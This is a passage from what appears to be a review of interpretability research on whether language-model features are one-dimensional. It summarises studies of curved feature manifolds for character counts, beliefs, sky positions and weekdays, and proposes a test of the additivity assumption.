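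Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a single line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would use more dimensions than necessary. They also showed that the model uses the curve. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line, and removing that part made its predictions worse mainly where a new line was due.

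The model also uses rotation to compare the current character count with the line's width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count to line up with the curve for the width at a chosen offset, so that their dot product is large when few characters remain. This is further evidence against one-dimensional features, and it fits the restatement, which Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, use to define a feature manifold. It also means that even a very accurate linear probe is weak evidence that a feature has only one dimension.

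The direction that represents a feature can also change with the feature's value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 represents its estimates of a distribution's mean and spread on curved surfaces, and that the best probe direction rotates as the mean changes. This contradicts the claim that a feature has one fixed direction. The paper also proposes that, near any given point, the mean and the spread affect the activations in separate subspaces, so addition may still hold approximately.

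Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in open models with about 100 billion parameters. They could decode the positions of objects on a sphere from most of the models, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees in the better cases. They tested the map on objects left out of the fit and checked that it did not simply come from a flat map. A sphere needs three dimensions, so this result too counts against the idea that all features are one-dimensional. But decoding can't show whether the models use the map.

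Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the model's answers. They suggest that such curves explain several known problems with dictionaries. For example, two training runs can divide the same curve into different pieces, and strengthening a single entry can push an activation off the curve, as adding Tuesday to Friday did in the example above. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the problems were known.

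Bhalla and colleagues describe these shapes as outside the linear representation hypothesis, by which they mean the version with one direction per concept. Their mathematical model contradicts that version but meets the restatement's requirement that the contributions of different concepts add. They adopt addition as a working assumption and explicitly do not claim that real networks satisfy it. Their model doesn't require scaling, so a concept's points need not form rays.

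The restatement's two remaining requirements are therefore undecided for language models. A direct test would take a known curve, such as the one for weekdays, and vary how strongly a text suggests a particular day. If the restatement is right, the activation should move along that day's ray without turning towards another day. It should also shift by the same vector when an unrelated feature, such as the language of the text, changes.
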